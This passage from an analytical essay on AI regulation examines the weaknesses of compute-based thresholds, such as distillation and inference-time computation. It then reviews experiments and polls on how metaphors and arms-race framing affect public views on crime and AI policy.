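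Regulators also have to trust developers' own calculations of how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check these figures. Cloud companies already keep billing records that would help with this. Programs that look at power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-proof way would take up to four years to develop, then another four to become common.

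### Small models and long answers

Training computation is a proxy for ability, as travel time was for lives saved in New York's firehouse studies, but developers now have several ways to make models more capable without using more computation to train them. One is distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". These answers are more useful to the student than ordinary web pages. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill its models.

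Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student model on 2 trillion tokens generated by Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes $6ND$, or $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Generating the text takes the teacher about two operations per parameter per token, or $1.6 \times 10^{24}$. Even if the developer counts both, the total is only a fifth of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. The teacher's own training, which another company probably paid for, used nearly twenty times that total.

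A developer can also have a model do more computation each time someone uses it. The model might work through a problem in many steps before it answers, or try the problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty. This is a realistic way to turn a mediocre model into a capable one for tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as writing software that must pass a test or attempting a break-in. It helps less with an essay, because someone has to decide which of the fifty versions is best.

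If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, fifty attempts at a task take about $10^{17}$ operations. After a hundred million such tasks, the developer has used $10^{25}$ operations, as many as the EU's training threshold, but none of them count toward it.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the threshold rules ties an obligation to computation at the time of use. In the paper's example, a developer might use $10^{24}$ training operations and enough computation afterwards to get an ability that would normally take $10^{26}$. Nobody has established how much later computation is needed to replace a given amount of training, and the amount must vary by task. Ansari also writes that, because of recent methods, training computation no longer determines capability. That is correct if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But the companies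 with the strongest models still spend enormous sums on training, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get the same results without it.

Methods keep improving, which weakens this proxy as well as chip controls, even if developers aren't trying to avoid the rules. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. At those rates, a model that took $10^{25}$ operations one year would take between $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ two years later, well below the EU's threshold.

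Regulators could instead watch how people use models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and finds that companies already have the basic technology for fifteen of them. But checking millions of requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than asking a developer about one training run. These methods also work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a capable government determined to evade it, and someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions.

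### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but say thresholds were only meant for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Ansari agrees that they remain useful for this. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Thresholds also spare universities and small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless.

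By this standard, catching a harmless model is a minor error. Its developer does some paperwork, and the second stage of testing finds nothing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it never reaches that second stage. Distillation and computation at the time of use both cause misses.

The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results or number of users. The threshold is therefore a presumption that regulators can correct in both directions, provided they learn about the model in time. SB 53 gives regulators no equivalent power, so a model trained with less than $10^{26}$ operations is outside the law no matter how capable it is.

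Article 51(3) of the AI Act also lets the Commission change the threshold as technology advances, though the Act contains no formula for doing so. In *Hardware-Level Governance*, Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to $10^{26}$ and review it regularly. The computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. At that rate, raising the threshold tenfold would offset about 20 months of growth.

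Raising the threshold would save paperwork but let more distilled models through, while lowering it would catch more of them along with many ordinary models. No single number can solve both problems, because the computation used for the largest models is rising while the computation needed for a given ability is falling. A regulator could keep the present threshold as a first filter and add a second based on tests of what a model can do, including when it has plenty of time to answer. This would cost more and depend on tests that METR's researchers already struggle to keep up to date.

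In September 2026 the EU's threshold was still $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The United States has had no federal reporting threshold based on training computation since Trump revoked Biden's executive order. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

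## Experiments on whether a metaphor changes policy choices

Psychologists can test whether a metaphor changes policy choices by giving two groups of people the same facts in different words and comparing what they choose. They call a difference caused only by the wording a framing effect. The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime in an invented city, and psychologists still disagree about whether the effect exists and, if it does, how large it is.

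### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students in California a short report on crime in "Addison". Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

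The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone wanted to catch the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The psychologists therefore sorted the students' suggestions into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or a search for causes. Enforcement made up 74% of suggestions from students who had read the beast metaphor and 56% from those who had read the virus metaphor. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

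In a second experiment, the two reports differed by one word: "Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus". Enforcement made up 71% of suggestions in the beast group and 54% in the virus group. The words had no effect when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither. The metaphor's position also mattered in two experiments that asked people which part of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, the groups barely differed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers fit the facts that follow a metaphor into the structure it provides, much as Schön's planners picked out the facts that suited their story about a slum.

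The metaphors reportedly shifted opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8 or 9. But the samples were too small to measure the effect precisely. In the one-word experiment, the difference of 17 points has a margin of error of about 12, so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 29 points.

### A version without the metaphor

These results don't show which of the two words changed students' choices. After a plain report, 74% might have chosen enforcement, which would mean that "beast" had no effect and "virus" made readers more lenient, or 56% might have, which would mean that "virus" had no effect and "beast" made them harsher. Both words might also have shifted readers in the same direction by different amounts. To find out, researchers need a third group that reads the report without a metaphor.

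Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a group that read "Crime is a problem". They noticed that later phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", fit both a beast and a virus and might reinforce the opening metaphor. Half of the readers got these phrases and half got plainer ones. All of them ranked five policies. The researchers classed three as enforcement (street patrols, longer sentences and neighbourhood watch) and two as reform (education and jobs).

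The first experiment took place in the Netherlands with 253 people, and the next two in the United States with 259 and 252. The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of them. In the first two experiments, people also stated their preferences before reading the report. All three groups moved towards enforcement after reading it, including the group that had read only about a "problem". This shift probably came from reading about a crime wave, though the question before the report concerned large cities in general and the one after it concerned a single city in trouble.

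Each of the first three experiments had about 250 people and less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so Steen and his colleagues ran a fourth with 1,026 people. They again found no difference. The table shows how many people in four of the experiments put enforcement first.

| Experiment | Usable answers | "Beast" | "Virus" | "Problem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% | Not tested |
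| 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% | Not tested |
| 2014, largest of the four | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | Not tested |

### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that neighbourhood watch programmes were in the wrong category. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated the programmes at 59 in 2011, but a new group rated them at 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the policy to the reform category and reanalysed part of the 2014 data alongside a new experiment of their own. In both, people who had read about a beast chose enforcement about 5 percentage points more often than people who had read about a virus.

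The new ratings were a good reason to reclassify neighbourhood watch, but the result depends heavily on that decision. Under the old classification, the difference between the groups in the combined data was reversed. Most of the effect came from neighbourhood watch, which 32% of the virus group and 20% of the beast group ranked first. The beast group was also somewhat more likely to choose economic welfare and jobs (24% to 18%), contrary to the theory's prediction.

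Their last experiment left out the disputed policy and offered only street patrols and education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. The margin of error on that 7.6-point difference is about 8.5 points, so the experiment alone can't rule out that the words made no difference. The researchers reported a statistically significant result because they instead tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor (54.4% did). They also reported that political party now mattered more than the metaphor. Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement, while the metaphor shifted choices by 5 to 7 points.

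Thibodeau and Boroditsky also argued that "problem" was not a neutral word. When they asked people how severe each description made crime sound, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". They are right that an experimenter can't remove a metaphor and leave everything else the same. But "problem" is still a useful comparison, because an official who gives up a vivid metaphor will probably replace it with something equally bland. The evidence from 2014 suggests that this change wouldn't lead readers to choose a different policy.

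### One word or a whole way of describing a subject

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) was inconclusive. It had usable answers from 115 people, nearly all of them students. About a quarter suggested enforcement and reform equally. When the researchers left these people out, the beast group favoured enforcement more than the virus group did, with a p-value of 0.034 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give 0.068, above the customary limit of 0.05. When the researchers counted the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference wasn't significant either.

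Christmann and Göhring nevertheless called the replication successful. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, repeats that verdict from their abstract and doesn't list the four experiments from 2014. Anyone who checked only the atlas would think the original finding was better supported than it is.

A later meta-analysis combined 91 experiments on political subjects, with 34,783 participants in all. Each experiment compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, so the analysis left out the 2011 studies and included the four from 2014. It measured effects as

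$$d = \frac{\text{average with metaphor} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

To make $d$ easier to interpret, suppose that 50% of people who read the plain version support a policy. The last column below shows what percentage would support it after reading the metaphorical version, if opinions follow a bell curve.

| Type of metaphor | Experiments | $d$ | Support after the metaphor |
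|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 55 | 0.04 | 51.6% |
| Concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 58.7% |
| Both types together | 91 | 0.11 | 54.4% |

A writer who mentions "financial pain" or a "debt virus" is using metaphorical words. A journalist who covers an election as a game, reporting mainly on who is ahead, is using a metaphorical concept, even if the coverage contains no sporting terms. By this measure, metaphorical concepts had more than five times the effect of metaphorical words. The difference matters here because borrowed models are closer to concepts. For example, an official who thinks of AI as a race will ask who is ahead even if the word "race" never appears in a memo.

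Some of the larger effect, however, probably comes from the facts rather than the wording, because an article about who is ahead in the polls contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies. The true averages may also be lower than those in the table. Experiments published in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, books and conference papers. That gap could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if journals were more likely to publish striking results.

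### Arms-race messages and human-like words for AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on how Americans think about AI and China, which they published in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
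- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both. The articles had little effect on these ratings, except that the one quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, according to Zhang and Dafoe.

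That exception could be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Oddly, the article quoting Hawking had no clear effect, though it gave the same warning about war. Even the people who read no article had heard about an arms race, so the experiment tested arguments about the race, not the arms-race comparison itself.

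A Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 found a larger shift. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), support for building AI weapons rose to 53% when people imagined that another country was developing them, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%. This isn't a framing effect, because a rival's weapons are a new fact that may sensibly change people's minds.

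Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing words alone in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages to read about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version described AI in human terms, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think", where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works.

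The human-like wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for both kinds of AI, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people, who read articles about the dangers of AI, came to think worse of AI's effect on society and became less confident in safety testing. One of these articles compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons, but the articles also gave reasons to worry, so the experiment can't isolate the comparison's effect.

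The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly reports that 21% of participants said their understanding had changed after they read definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to describe it as conscious. People seem much more willing to revise their ideas about AI when they learn something than when only the vocabulary changes.

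### How the public weighs the lead against the rules

Politicians who say that regulation would make America lose its lead over China can point to polls in which people want that lead. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). In response, 43% said "extremely" or "very" important, 34% said "somewhat", and 22% said "not too" or "not at all". Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

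RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on an earlier survey that asked 2,000 people to rate American leadership in developing and using AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). 37% chose 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. That reads too much into the answers, because neither Pew nor RAND asked what people would give up to lead. Respondents could call leadership important without weighing it against anything else.

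Polls that mention a tradeoff get different answers. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Swartz's polling firm, Change Research. When they had to choose, most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. In the firm's survey a year earlier, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

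The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. Its June survey of 1,007 people paired most options with the strongest objection to them, a demanding test of support. But the institute recruited respondents from panels that anyone can join, and TIME describes it as an advocate of "a more cautious path" on AI. Change Research found much the same thing, which gives the results more weight.

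Most voters apparently want America to lead in AI and also want AI regulated, just as the people in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment wanted both military investment and cooperation. Pollsters who ask voters to choose between the two are asking them to assume that regulation would end America's lead. A respondent who doubts this could choose regulation without being willing to fall behind. The polls are therefore good evidence that the race argument hasn't turned most voters against regulation, but poor evidence of how large a lead they would give up for it.

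### A few minutes and many years

These experiments mostly measured what members of the public thought shortly after reading a text. The people who design budgets, fire services and AI laws know more about their subject, hear from rivals who describe it differently, and may use one model for years. Their knowledge might protect them from a misleading metaphor. In 2011, for example, the beast and virus reports influenced Republicans less than other people, possibly because Republicans already had firmer views on crime.

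Repetition could work in the opposite direction. The meta-analysis counted only the first time people saw a message, so it can't show whether effects fade or build up, and Hou and colleagues say that gradual, continued exposure to human-like language might still matter. The 2011 finding about which topics people chose to investigate suggests one way it could. Suppose two officials each commission ten studies of crime a year, and the difference between 40% and 22% lasts. After five years, the official who thinks of crime as a beast will have 20 studies of police and prisons, and the one who thinks of it as a virus will have 11. Each will then have evidence for the approach they started with. Nobody has tested whether the difference lasts.

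Experiments on policymakers are rarer. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to US state legislators and found that stories about it were as persuasive as expert information. This suggests that elected officials don't respond only to technical evidence. But stories also contain information, so the finding doesn't show whether changing only the metaphor would affect legislators' responses.

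Outside an experiment, a metaphor may only reflect what people already wanted, as "blight" perhaps did. *From tools to thieves (2025)* treats the metaphors Americans choose for AI as a sign of what they already think about it. Psychologists avoid this problem by randomly assigning the word each person reads, but no government has randomly assigned models to its planners.

A borrowed model can also affect decisions without persuading anyone. Federal staff in the 1960s had to fill in programme memoranda whether or not they believed in systems analysis. Someone who reads that crime is a beast can still write "improve the schools" on a blank page, but an official's form may have no place for that answer. To study this, researchers could give trained analysts the same planning problem but different models, let them work for several weeks, and record which data they ask for and which options they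 never consider.
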